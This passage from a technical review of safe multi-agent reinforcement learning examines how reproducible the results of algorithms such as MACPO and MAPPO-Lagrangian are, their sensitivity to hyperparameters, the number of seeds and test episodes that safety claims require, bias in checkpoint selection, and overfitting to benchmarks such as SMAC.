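Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with five seeds on three simulated robots, each divided among agents in three ways. Training started from unsafe policies, and both algorithms soon brought the cost to zero on every task except the two-armed peg-in-hole task, where it was almost zero. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its hard limit, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward.

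Two years later, Ji and colleagues ran their own implementations on the Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks. The table gives reward as a fraction of unconstrained MAPPO's reward, and cost as a multiple of the limit of 25, so a cost above 1.00 exceeds the limit. The paper's main table omits Swimmer, so that row comes from the raw scores in its appendix.

| Robot and number of agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
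|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Ant, 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hopper, 3 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Humanoid, 2 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Walker2d, 2 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| Swimmer, 2 | 0.70 | 2.39 | −0.10 | 0.83 |

On the seven tasks in the main table, MAPPO-Lagrangian always stayed within the limit, while MACPO exceeded it on four. MACPO, the algorithm with the hard limit, had looked steadier in 2021 but now looked less reliable. The order was reversed on Swimmer, where MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was more than twice the limit. The paper states that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on velocity tasks, but its tables contradict this.

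This is not a strict replication, because the 2021 tasks penalise contact with obstacles and unsafe areas, while the velocity tasks penalise speeding. Speed also earns the reward in the velocity tasks, so the best permitted policy speeds on as many steps as the cost limit allows. An algorithm that aims for that limit will sometimes land just above it. This may be all that explains MACPO's 1.03 on Hopper, but the table gives no measure of spread to check. An overshoot of 20 or 30 percent is harder to explain this way. MACPO's extra cost also did not always come with more reward. It earned more than MAPPO-Lagrangian on the two-agent HalfCheetah, but less than half as much on Hopper and Walker2d.

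### The same library in other hands

Shmueli and Shperberg come closer to a replication. They needed baselines for their own method, so they ran MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian from SafePO, Ji and colleagues' algorithm library, on three of the same tasks with the library's default settings. The table compares the original scores with theirs after ten million steps, with a limit of 25 throughout.

| Robot and number of agents | Algorithm | Original reward | Original cost | Rerun reward | Rerun cost |
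|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | MACPO | 2,169 | 3.4 | 798 | 10.5 |
| Ant, 2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2,423 | 0.0 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| Ant, 4 | MACPO | 2,172 | 0.2 | 1,287 | 23.6 |
| Ant, 4 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2,171 | 0.0 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | MACPO | 2,470 | 32.1 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,751 | 0.3 | 1,141 | 0.0 |

Rewards were 14 to 63 percent lower in the rerun. Compliance with the cost limit changed in only one of the six cases, MACPO on HalfCheetah, where the cost went from 28 percent above the limit to 12 percent below it, although the new figure averages only two runs. MACPO had the higher cost on all three tasks in both studies. The two groups may have trained for different lengths of time. They also measured results differently, since Shmueli and Shperberg averaged the last episodes of training and Ji and colleagues ran separate evaluations.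 We therefore can't tell from the rerun why the rewards fell, but it suggests that readers should not expect to get the published numbers by running the published code.

Agreement was weaker under strict limits. Shmueli and Shperberg repeated the runs with limits of 0.2 and 1 on the two Ants and 5 on HalfCheetah, close to those Gu and colleagues had set for their obstacle tasks. After one million steps, MACPO met all three limits but earned very little reward. After ten million, it had learned to move faster, and its cost was about six times the limit on the two-agent Ant, more than three times the limit on the four-agent Ant and exactly at the limit on HalfCheetah. MAPPO-Lagrangian slightly exceeded the limit on the two-agent Ant after one million steps and met all three limits after ten million. Whether MACPO satisfies the constraint on an Ant thus depends on the limit and on how long it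 is trained.

### One algorithm in several code bases

Ji and colleagues also compared SafePO with older implementations of the same algorithms on four navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, all with a single agent. The results differed most for TRPO-Lagrangian on a simulated Humanoid with a speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian is related to MAPPO-Lagrangian and combines a trust region with a learned penalty weight.

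- In SafePO it reached a cost of 2.38 times the limit and 72 percent of PPO's reward.
- In Safety Starter Agents, an older library from OpenAI, the cost was 0.01 times the limit, but the reward was only 5 percent of PPO's.
- In the library RL-Safety-Algorithms the cost was 0.79 times the limit and the reward 71 percent of PPO's.

The result from the OpenAI library is another case where the cost was low because the robot did little. The other two results are more troubling for anyone who trusts published scores, because the robots earned almost the same reward but one version incurred three times the cost of the other. A paper would report that TRPO-Lagrangian fails on this task if it used SafePO, but that it succeeds if it used RL-Safety-Algorithms.

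Humanoid is an extreme case, but compliance often differs between implementations of the same algorithm. The comparison covers four algorithms on ten tasks, with two or three implementations of each algorithm. In 17 of the 40 combinations of algorithm and task, at least one implementation met the limit and at least one exceeded it. Some exceeded it so narrowly that a few more runs might reverse the result, but in 13 of the 17, an implementation exceeded the limit by more than 10 percent.

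Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the older code. They divide each implementation's average reward across the ten tasks by its average cost, and SafePO has the highest ratio for every algorithm. But the ratio does not depend on whether the cost limit was met. For TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO exceeded the limit on five tasks, compared with three for the OpenAI library and two for RL-Safety-Algorithms, so an operator who cares about compliance would rank it last.

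Two code bases can also produce similar results. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) checked *CRAX*, their single-agent safety benchmark that runs on graphics processors, against Safety-Gymnasium on a speed-limited Ant. They trained PPO-Lagrangian, the single-agent counterpart of MAPPO-Lagrangian, with ten seeds on each benchmark. The two versions used different physics code, network sizes and optimiser defaults. Both reached a reward of nearly 3,000 with a cost around the limit of 25, although the CRAX version learned about twice as fast and overshot the limit less. They picked this one task because the two benchmarks could be aligned closely on it, so the result shows that reproduction is possible but not how often it happens.

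### What papers leave out

Researchers had documented similar problems with single agents years earlier. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Henderson and colleagues (2018), among others, found that scores for the same algorithm on the same task varied considerably between papers. Small choices in the code, which authors rarely reported, can affect performance as much as the new idea a paper presents. Henderson and colleagues therefore asked authors to publish every experimental detail, including the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each learning step), the tuning procedure, and how they evaluated both the new method and the baselines.

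Gorsane and colleagues found similar problems in 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often they evaluated the policies during training, or how many test runs each evaluation used. Ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which part produces the gain, had become much more common, but about 40 percent of the papers from 2021 still had none.

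They also compared the win rates that different papers reported for QMIX, the most popular method in their collection, which learns a joint estimate of the team's future reward. These rates differed widely on the same StarCraft battles. For one battle, different versions of the game environment and different training lengths explained part of the spread, but papers that matched on every reported detail still disagreed. If a new method beats QMIX in such a paper, the reader can't easily tell whether the new method is good or that paper's version of QMIX performs poorly.

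The survey covers cooperative MARL in general, so it does not separately describe how researchers report safety costs. Ji and colleagues' tables, published a year later, list average costs without any measure of spread. Some papers from 2026 report far more. Tomilin and colleagues trained ten seeds for most comparisons and published confidence intervals, full settings and code. Shmueli and Shperberg give standard deviations and a complete list of settings. They also disclose a fault in their software, which uses the seed number only to label each run and never passes it to the random number generators. The runs are still independent samples, but nobody could reproduce any one of them exactly. These examples are encouraging, but it would take another survey to show whether they are typical.

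### Settings that change reward and leave cost alone

Even with identical code, a comparison depends on the settings. Tomilin and colleagues tested how much, again with single agents. In their Point Push task, a small rolling robot pushes a block to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. Under the default settings, FOCOPS, which restricts each update in its own way, earned a reward of 50. Three methods that build on PPO earned between 25 and 34: PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID (which adjusts the penalty weight with a more elaborate controller) and P3O (which raises a penalty while the cost is too high).

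The researchers then lowered the PPO clip from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of the three PPO methods rose to between 81 and 82, well above FOCOPS, which does not use the clip. Tuning FOCOPS's settings raised its reward to 71 at best, even with longer training. The clip has nothing to do with safety, and its default value came from a library whose developers had tuned it for robots without cost limits. By lowering the PPO methods' rewards, that default may largely explain why FOCOPS seems especially well suited to navigation in the benchmark's main results.

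The comparison between MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian has the same weakness. Ji and colleagues set the clipping parameter to 0.2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and MACPO has no such parameter, so a different value might have changed which algorithm got the higher reward.

Tomilin and colleagues tried eleven combinations of general learning settings for PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push. The reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, a factor of 17, while the cost ranged only from 24.6 to 25.1. On this evidence, a claim that PPO-Lagrangian keeps its cost near the limit is much more robust to changes in settings than a claim that it gets a higher or lower reward than FOCOPS.

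This is probably because the algorithm measures its cost throughout training and corrects it. A poor learning rate can leave the robot bad at pushing blocks, but the Lagrange multiplier still pushes its cost towards 25. The result implies less about deployment, because the multiplier acts only during training. If the operator freezes the policies and a slippery floor then raises the cost, nothing in PPO-Lagrangian brings it back down.

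When a method aims for the cost limit, a trivial change in cost can also turn a strict pass into a failure, or the reverse. In four of the eleven combinations, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 25.1, which counts as a failure because the limit is 25. P3O's cost exceeded 25 in nine of its eleven combinations, but never by more than 0.9. A table that reports only the share of tasks on which each method was "safe" could therefore change a lot. Readers need the cost itself, and a designer who needs the cost to stay below 25 should probably train with a limit below 25.

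Results were less steady on a task in which a robot arm reaches for targets among hazards. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose to 32 when the researchers removed the bonus for varied actions, and P3O's reached almost 50 with a lower learning rate. The sweeps used only three seeds per setting, which can make results look more uniform than they are. In the main comparison, which used ten seeds and longer training, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on Point Push under the default settings was 17.6, well outside the narrow range from the sweep.

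### Settings of the safety mechanism itself

Compliance seems to survive changes to general learning settings better than reward rankings do, at least for single agents within one code base. It seems to survive a change of code base less well, perhaps because a second implementation can also differ in how it estimates and corrects cost. Experiments that directly alter the correction support that explanation.

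Ji and colleagues warn that methods with a learned penalty weight are sensitive to how fast the weight changes. If it changes too fast, the cost swings around the limit, and if too slowly, the algorithm takes too long to find safe policies. Shmueli and Shperberg measured this with their own method, CA-MAMBA, on a HalfCheetah divided between two agents. With a limit of 5, it ended with an average cost of 18.2. Making the weight change ten times as fast lowered the average cost to 4.6, within the limit, but also lowered the reward by 25 percent. With a limit of 25, which the method already met, the same change cut the cost from 16.6 to zero and the reward by 55 percent. Neither speed met the strict limits on the two Ant tasks.

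Tomilin and colleagues found an even more sensitive setting in PPO-Sauté, a single-agent method in which the robot observes how much of its cost budget remains. The setting controls how the method discounts that budget over time. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, changing it from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the average cost from 94 to 0.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to slightly below zero.

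Settings that work on one task can also fail on another. Shmueli and Shperberg chose settings for their robot tasks for a PID controller, which adjusts the weight on cost as in PPO-PID. They then used the same settings in an eight-against-eight StarCraft battle with a limit of zero losses. The controller set the weight roughly equal to the number of soldiers lost, so losing all eight raised it to 8, several times the level at which cost and reward count equally. This happened within the first 600 steps, before the agents had learned to fight. The agents then avoided combat and never won, as they had under the fixed high weight described earlier. With the slower adjustment rule that CA-MAMBA normally uses, the same agents won 95 percent of their battles at an average cost of about 2.

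## How many training runs and test episodes a safety claim needs

An algorithm's measured cost varies by chance even when the code and settings stay the same. The seed affects which policies training produces, and the starting conditions and random events of each test episode affect how those policies score. An operator who has already chosen a set of policies for the warehouse only needs to account for variation between test episodes. A researcher who claims that a training method is safe also needs to account for variation between training runs, because the next person to use the method will get different policies.

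### Luck in training and luck in testing

Suppose a researcher trains k sets of policies with different seeds and tests each set for m episodes. The uncertainty in the overall average has two parts:

variance of the average = σ²_run / k + σ²_episode / (k × m)

Here σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one trained team. Extra test episodes shrink only the σ_episode term. With three training runs, the σ_run term is still σ²_run/3, even with a million episodes per run.

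Results can vary much more between training runs than between sets of test episodes. Zheng and colleagues trained SafeDiSTL with six seeds on their package-pushing task and tested each run for 500 episodes. With two obstacles, the safe success rate averaged 16.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.0 percentage points between runs. Chance in the test episodes alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, so nearly all of the variation came from training.

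A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true value. For SafeDiSTL's average, the interval runs from about 5 to 28 percent, or 11.5 points either side. Testing each team for five million episodes instead of 500 would narrow that to 11.4 points, while training 24 teams instead of six would narrow it to about 4.6 points. Treating the 3,000 test episodes as 3,000 independent trials of the method would wrongly give an interval of only 1.3 points either side.

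With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian is far larger than chance would explain. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's safe-success rate was 3.5 percent and MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 2.2 percent. The ratio of these rates is the lower figure in the paper's claim of "1.6-5.1x the safe-success rate in transport". A 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 4 percentage points, so the two methods could be equally good. If the true difference is 1.3 points, detecting it reliably would take about 30 training runs of each method.

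Zheng and colleagues used the same 500 starting conditions for every method, which makes the comparisons fairer. But if those conditions were unusually easy, all the methods would look better than they are.

More training runs also don't make the next run's result more predictable. With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's teams avoided it in 82.0 percent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points between runs. The confidence interval for the average is roughly 76 to 88 percent. For an operator who trains one new team from scratch, the corresponding range is 66 to 98 percent if results follow a bell curve.

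Papers sometimes report a spread that covers only random variation between tests of the same policy. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to work in a computer terminal, repeats its whole evaluation three times. It states that the resulting standard deviation describes one fixed checkpoint, and that measuring the variation between independently trained policies requires separate training runs.

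### How quickly more seeds help

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much adding seeds reduces uncertainty. They trained eight single-agent algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest version of each of the eight CRAX tasks, then calculated the distance from the mean score to either end of its 95 percent interval. Averaged over the tasks, this distance was about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. It fell slowly as more seeds were added.

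With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 percent on two navigation tasks but about 30 percent on the three hardest tasks, where it was still about 30 percent with twenty seeds. The reported reason is that training occasionally fails to produce a useful policy.

A few seeds can also give false confidence. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty. The first three runs happened to agree but later ones did not, which a reader could not have known from the three-seed results alone.

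These percentages are averages over reward and cost, so they don't directly give the uncertainty in cost. But if an average cost of 22 had an uncertainty of 22 percent, the interval would run from about 17 to 27, and a reader could not tell whether the method meets a limit of 25.

### Why a robust average can hide an unsafe run

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how often a small number of training runs gives misleading results. They trained five single-agent algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, then drew smaller groups of runs at random to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. The median score across games, which was the usual summary, varied so much that settling a comparison took 50 to 100 runs, and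 one published ranking of two algorithms may have been reversed.

Few laboratories can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend a more stable summary, the interquartile mean. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. To show its uncertainty, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
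2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

"Stratified" means drawing separately within each task, so every task keeps its share of the data. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals are too narrow with three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as a default, but notes that it generally needs more data than older methods to give a tight interval.

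Dropping the extremes makes sense for reward, because a researcher usually wants to know what a typical run achieves, and one game on which an algorithm scores fifty times the human level would otherwise dominate the average. But the dropped runs may be the ones that matter for safety. Suppose eight training runs of the warehouse fleet end with average costs of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 200. The ordinary mean is about 28, above a limit of 25, but the interquartile mean is 3.5 because it leaves out the run with 200.

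In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report both the percentage of all episodes that were safe and the interquartile mean of the runs' safety rates. They tested single simulated robots, with ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed. One of their baselines is CPO, the single-agent method that MACPO extends. When a quadrotor had to fly a loop without rising above a ceiling, 70.0 percent of CPO's episodes were safe, but the interquartile mean was 83.3 percent. The interquartile mean can also be lower than the overall rate. For SAC-Lagrangian, a baseline with a learned penalty weight, 30.0 percent of episodes on a lane-keeping task were safe, but the interquartile mean was 16.7 percent.

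Both pairs of figures exactly match what we would see if each run had produced a policy that was either always safe or never safe, with seven safe runs out of ten for CPO and three out of ten for the other method. Other patterns could give the same numbers. But if this one is right, the last 999 test episodes of each run added almost no information to the first, and only more training runs would have added much.

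The bootstrap has a related blind spot. It can only redraw runs that happened, so if none of the ten runs had a violation, no redrawn set has one either. Yun and colleagues accordingly print an interval of 100 to 100 percent for several methods. One of these, on the lane-keeping task, simply subtracts a large penalty for violations and has no safety guarantee. Ten clean runs are encouraging, but they don't show that an eleventh would be clean. (The paper's own method does have a mathematical guarantee for a known model of the robot, so its case does not rest on counting alone.)

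Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which suit safety better. A performance profile shows the share of runs that scored above each possible threshold. Applied to cost, it would show how many runs exceeded 25, 50 and so on, so the run with a cost of 200 would stay visible.

### What a clean record shows

If a policy has a true violation rate p and the episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A low p makes a clean record likely, and a high p makes it unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

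(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. The table gives the bound for several numbers of trials.

| Trials, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The same formula works for training runs if a "trial" is a whole run and a "violation" is a run that produces an unsafe team. After five safe runs, up to 45 percent of future runs could be unsafe. If one run in ten is unsafe, a researcher with five seeds has a 59 percent chance of seeing no unsafe runs, and needs 29 seeds for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

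The bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If ten policies each complete 1,000 episodes without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate of any one policy is 0.30 percent. The upper bound on the share of future training runs that would produce an unsafe policy is 26 percent. Pooling all 10,000 episodes would give a bound of 0.03 percent, but this treats the episodes as independent, and episodes of the same policy tend to succeed or fail together.

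Recent papers vary widely in how much they test. Wang and colleagues, who developed the epigraph method for several agents, measure the violation rate over 100 episodes by default. A policy with no violations in those episodes could still have one in every 34. Zheng and colleagues used six seeds, with 128 test episodes per policy for navigation, 500 for transport and 1,000 for traffic. Gorsane and colleagues propose a protocol for cooperative agents with ten training runs, 32 episodes at each evaluation during training, and 320 episodes for the best policy found. They designed it to measure reward, and those numbers may be plenty for that purpose. For safety, 320 episodes without a violation give an upper bound of 0.93 percent on the violation rate.

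If a warehouse robot fleet runs one episode an hour and violates a constraint in 0.93 percent of episodes, it will have a violation about every four and a half days.

Even a good policy can fail such a test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs 299 episodes without a violation. A policy with a true rate of 0.5 percent would pass only 22 percent of the time. The tester can instead plan a longer test that tolerates a violation, such as 473 episodes with at most one. The tester has to choose the plan before starting, because the 95 percent confidence no longer holds if the test is extended whenever a violation occurs.

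The bound also assumes that the test episodes are drawn from the same conditions as later operation. A simulator can easily make episodes independent by resetting everything between them. On a real floor, consecutive hours share the same staff, worn wheels and rush of orders, so a thousand hours may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies usually takes more episodes than testing one. A standard approximation for the number of episodes per policy is:

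n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two violation rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 percent.

For violation rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the formula gives about 4,700 episodes per policy. Rates of 10 and 5 percent need only about 430, and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent need about 47,000. One policy's rate is half the other's in each case, but when violations are rarer, it takes more episodes to observe enough of them to compare the policies.

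Testing each policy for 100 episodes is too few to reliably distinguish a 1 percent violation rate from a 0.5 percent rate. The less safe policy would have more violations 47 percent of the time. The two would tie 35 percent of the time, usually because neither had any violations, and the safer policy would look worse 18 percent of the time.

Computing time does not justify such short tests in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps and tested each final policy for 128 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, 4,700 test episodes would take 4.7 million steps, less than 1 percent of the training. Their 128 episodes may well be enough to estimate an average cost near 25 but are too few to measure rare violations. Training more runs takes much more computing time, but a comparison between two training methods needs more runs however many episodes each policy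 is tested for.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and someone must choose which one to report or deploy. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many programs return the last checkpoint, although it may not be the best, and that researchers have rarely studied the alternatives systematically.

Picking the checkpoint with the best test score can be sensible. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for one simulated humanoid robot, one method's runs at closing a dishwasher peaked at an average success rate of 97.0 percent and ended at 27.2 percent, so an earlier checkpoint would be a better choice for deployment than the last one.

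Reporting the test score that was used to select a checkpoint tends to understate its true violation rate. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true violation rate of 5 percent, and a researcher tests each for 100 independent episodes. The best of the 20 will have about 1.4 violations on average, purely by luck, so the researcher would report a rate of about 1.4 percent instead of 5 percent. Testing more checkpoints makes the error larger, because a very low count becomes more likely.

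Across the main tasks in BiGym 2.0, the best checkpoint's success rate was 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher than the average of the last five, depending on the method. Some of that gap is selection bias and some is real decline late in training, as with the dishwasher. The benchmark reports the average of the last five checkpoints because that rule is fixed in advance.

Evaluation methods that take a maximum can bias scores enough to reverse a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues found that such methods accounted for most of the apparent advantage of two Atari algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, over an older one, DER. When they evaluated DER with CURL's method, it scored far above CURL's published results.

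In safe reinforcement learning, selecting checkpoints for reward can also bias the measured cost. For example, Patel and Truong's "feasible return" depends on which checkpoints had a measured cost within the budget. A checkpoint whose true cost is slightly over budget can qualify by luck, and if it also runs faster than the others, it is likely to be chosen.

The remedy is to choose a policy on one set of episodes and test it on another. *Credit Where It Matters* does this by choosing checkpoints on validation tasks and keeping the benchmark for the final test. The protocol of Gorsane and colleagues tests the chosen policy again on ten times as many episodes as each earlier evaluation. Safety studies could also compare checkpoints by their worst result over a small number of episodes instead of their average, as *For SALE* (2023) does for single agents. It also keeps the final test episodes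 separate. Choosing by the worst result favours consistent policies over ones that usually do very well but occasionally fail badly, although so few episodes will often miss a rare failure.

The same problem arises when an operator trains several fleets and installs the first one that passes. If ten fleets each have a true violation rate of 1 percent, each has a 5 percent chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, and there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. Retesting the fleet that passed, on new episodes, would catch most of these false passes.

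### Harms too rare to test for

Some harms are so rare that no practical test could show they are rare enough. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. The calculation uses the clean-record bound, with miles in place of episodes. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

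Measuring the rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes reported to the police are much more common, at about 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one, about a month's driving, would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

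A warehouse operator might require that robots seriously injure someone no more than once in a million robot-hours. Showing this would take about three million robot-hours without a serious injury, which is 17 years for twenty robots running around the clock. A company with 100,000 robots would reach three million hours in a little over a day, but its staff would be working among the robots before their safety had been shown. If the company then retrained the policies, those hours would provide little evidence about the new ones.

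A simulator can produce the hours faster, but they are useful as evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the ways people get hurt. An operator can also track a more frequent event, such as a robot passing within half a metre of someone at speed, and a few thousand hours may be enough for that. The operator would then need separate evidence of how often such near misses lead to injuries.

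## Whether a gain holds for other tasks, team sizes and partners

More training runs and test episodes give a better estimate of an algorithm's cost, but only on the task the researchers chose. An operator may change the floor plan, double the fleet or add machines from another supplier. A benchmark gain is useful to that operator only if it holds after such changes.

### Tuning to one benchmark

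Environment overfitting means tuning an algorithm to one benchmark so closely that it does well there but badly over the target distribution, the range of environments in which it should work. Gorsane and colleagues take this definition from Whiteson and colleagues (2011). For the warehouse, the target distribution would include every floor plan, order pattern and fleet size the operator expects.

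A policy can overfit by memorising one layout, which a test on new layouts would reveal. Researchers can also overfit the algorithm by keeping the ideas and settings that work on a popular benchmark. The algorithm may then produce poor policies when it trains them from scratch for a different task, which only a different benchmark would reveal.

The best-documented case in cooperative MARL is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a 2019 set of battles against the game's built-in opponent. SMAC has 23 maps, but researchers have not agreed on which ones to use for comparisons. The survey of 75 papers found that many tested on only one benchmark and a handful of its maps.

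Gorsane and colleagues showed that the choice of maps can change how algorithms compare. They reanalysed the data that SMAC's creators had published with the benchmark, which covered four algorithms, with five training runs of each on 14 maps. Two of the algorithms were VDN, which estimates the team's future reward by adding up an estimate for each agent, and QMIX, which combines the agents' estimates more flexibly. Over all 14 maps, QMIX performed better and learned faster, as the creators had reported. On a selection of six maps that is common in the literature (two easy, two medium and two hard), QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

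There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14. The reanalysis shows that a reasonable-looking choice can erase a gain, but not how often a choice made without that aim would do so. Researchers in safe MARL have similar freedom to choose robots, ways of dividing them among agents, and cost limits.

By 2021, the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most of the popular SMAC maps. Gorsane and colleagues ask how much the field had overfitted to SMAC by then.

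### Winning without seeing the battle

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found that many SMAC maps did not test what researchers thought they did. They trained "open-loop" policies that could observe only the time step and the agent's own identity. These policies could not see enemies or teammates, so they could learn only a schedule of actions.

With MAPPO as the training algorithm, the open-loop policies did as well as normal ones on several maps and won often on others. Counting both MAPPO and QMIX, some open-loop policy learned to play well on all but four maps. The soldiers' types and starting positions were the same in every episode, so a schedule of actions that won once would usually win again.

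A warehouse benchmark with fixed starting positions and fixed orders would have the same flaw. A robot could learn to turn left at second 12 and stop at second 30, and record no collisions without using its sensors to avoid anything. It would then hit a pallet left in its path.

SMACv2, the replacement that Ellis and colleagues built, draws the soldiers' types and starting positions at random for each episode and gives different types different sight and attack ranges. Open-loop policies failed on every map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. In a harder variant, only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it, so teammates have to infer the enemy's presence from that agent's behaviour. Warehouse robots face a similar problem when only one can see a person behind a shelf. QMIX and MAPPO struggled with the harder variant, although they came close to solving some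 of the same battles when every agent could see every enemy in range.

Researchers were still using SMAC's maps in 2026, alongside newer suites. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited 37 popular scenarios, drawn from a rebuilt version of SMAC and SMACv2, the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and simulated robots divided among several agents. They trained policies with and without memory on each scenario and compared the rewards. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 43 percent of the scenarios.

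This flaw is milder than the one in SMAC, since a policy without memory can still react to its current observations. But it matters for safety, because a robot without memory cannot allow for a person who has just stepped behind a shelf, and more than half of these scenarios would not penalise it for that.

The divided robots are the closest to the standard safe MARL tasks. In an earlier paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) report that agents with no observations, not even the time, still earned a fair reward on several of these robot tasks. The researchers did not measure cost, so the result does not show whether such agents could also keep to a speed limit.

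### One method, three constraints

Compliance with a constraint can depend on the task even more than reward does. Zheng and colleagues tested several variants of their method on all three of their simulated tasks: package pushing, navigation in radio contact and traffic control. The variants in the table divide the blame for a violation equally among the agents. They differ in whether training penalises only the worst violation so far or the violation at every step, and whether a simple rule or Adam, a common optimiser, updates the penalty weight. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of episodes without a violation, and the last gives the time over the traffic limit as a fraction of MAPPO's.

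| Method | Package, one obstacle | Radio contact | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 9.1 | 31.3 | 0.000 |
| Worst violation, simple rule | 74.4 | 2.6 | 0.005 |
| Worst violation, Adam | 75.3 | 0.4 | 1.000 |
| Every step, simple rule | 57.7 | 90.4 | 0.000 |

MACPO would appear to have solved the problem if a paper tested only traffic, but to have failed if it tested only the package task. The two variants that count the worst violation appear to perform similarly on the package task, but in traffic one almost eliminates overfilling while the other does no better than an algorithm that ignores the constraint. Counting every step looks best on radio contact, but agents trained that way both stayed in contact and reached their destination in only 12 percent of episodes.

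Zheng and colleagues trained new policies for each task, so in these failures the training method did not carry over from one task to another. Moving a policy to a new task without retraining would be a harder test.

### From three agents to ninety-six

Many policy networks cannot run in a larger team because they have a fixed number of inputs. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) introduces SS-MARL, a method that avoids this problem with a graph neural network. It represents each agent, obstacle and goal as a point and links it to the agents that can sense it or communicate with it. The network computes a message for each link, weights the messages by importance and adds them up. The sum has the same length whether an agent has two neighbours or ten, so the same policy can run in a team of any size.

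The researchers trained SS-MARL with three simulated agents, which had to reach their own goals without colliding. The limit was one collision per agent in a 100-step episode. They then tested the policy in larger teams without retraining it, running 100 tests of 200 steps each at every team size. With 96 agents, it succeeded in more than 90 percent of tests, with fewer than five collisions per agent.

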